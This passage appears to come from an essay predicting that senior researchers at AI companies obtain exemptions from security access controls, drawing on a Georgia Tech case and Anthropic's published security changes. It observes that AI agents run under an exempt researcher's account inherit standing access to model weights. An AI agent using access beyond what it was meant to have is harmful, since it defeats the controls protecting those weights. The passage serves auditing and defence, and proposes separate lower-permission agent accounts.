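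A star researcher at an AI company has similar bargaining power, and perhaps more, because a rival could make an offer the same week. But the company's leaders have a stronger reason to refuse, because they are protecting the company's own information, while Georgia Tech was protecting the government's. The executives probably also hold a lot of the company's shares, so a theft would cost them personally. This prediction is therefore the least certain of the five.

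Some exceptions already exist. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its next steps. It did not say who or what the exceptions were for, and many may concern old systems that cannot support a new control. By February 2026 the company had dropped fixed lists of required controls because it found them "overly rigid". JASON advised NSF to take a similar approach to its research facilities. This flexibility lets a company replace a poor control with a better one, but it can also make special treatment harder to spot because there is no fixed list to compare it with.

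Exempting researchers from access controls is riskier when they use AI agents. If a senior researcher has standing access to model weights and runs agents under the same account, the exemption also covers every agent. Companies could require agents to use separate accounts with fewer permissions.

An auditor could test this prediction with a complete list of exceptions that includes each holder's job. The prediction is wrong if senior researchers have no more exceptions than junior colleagues who do the same work, and if theirs expire just as promptly. The auditor would also have to check the list against the systems themselves, because the exemption at Georgia Tech would not have appeared on any list sent to the Pentagon.
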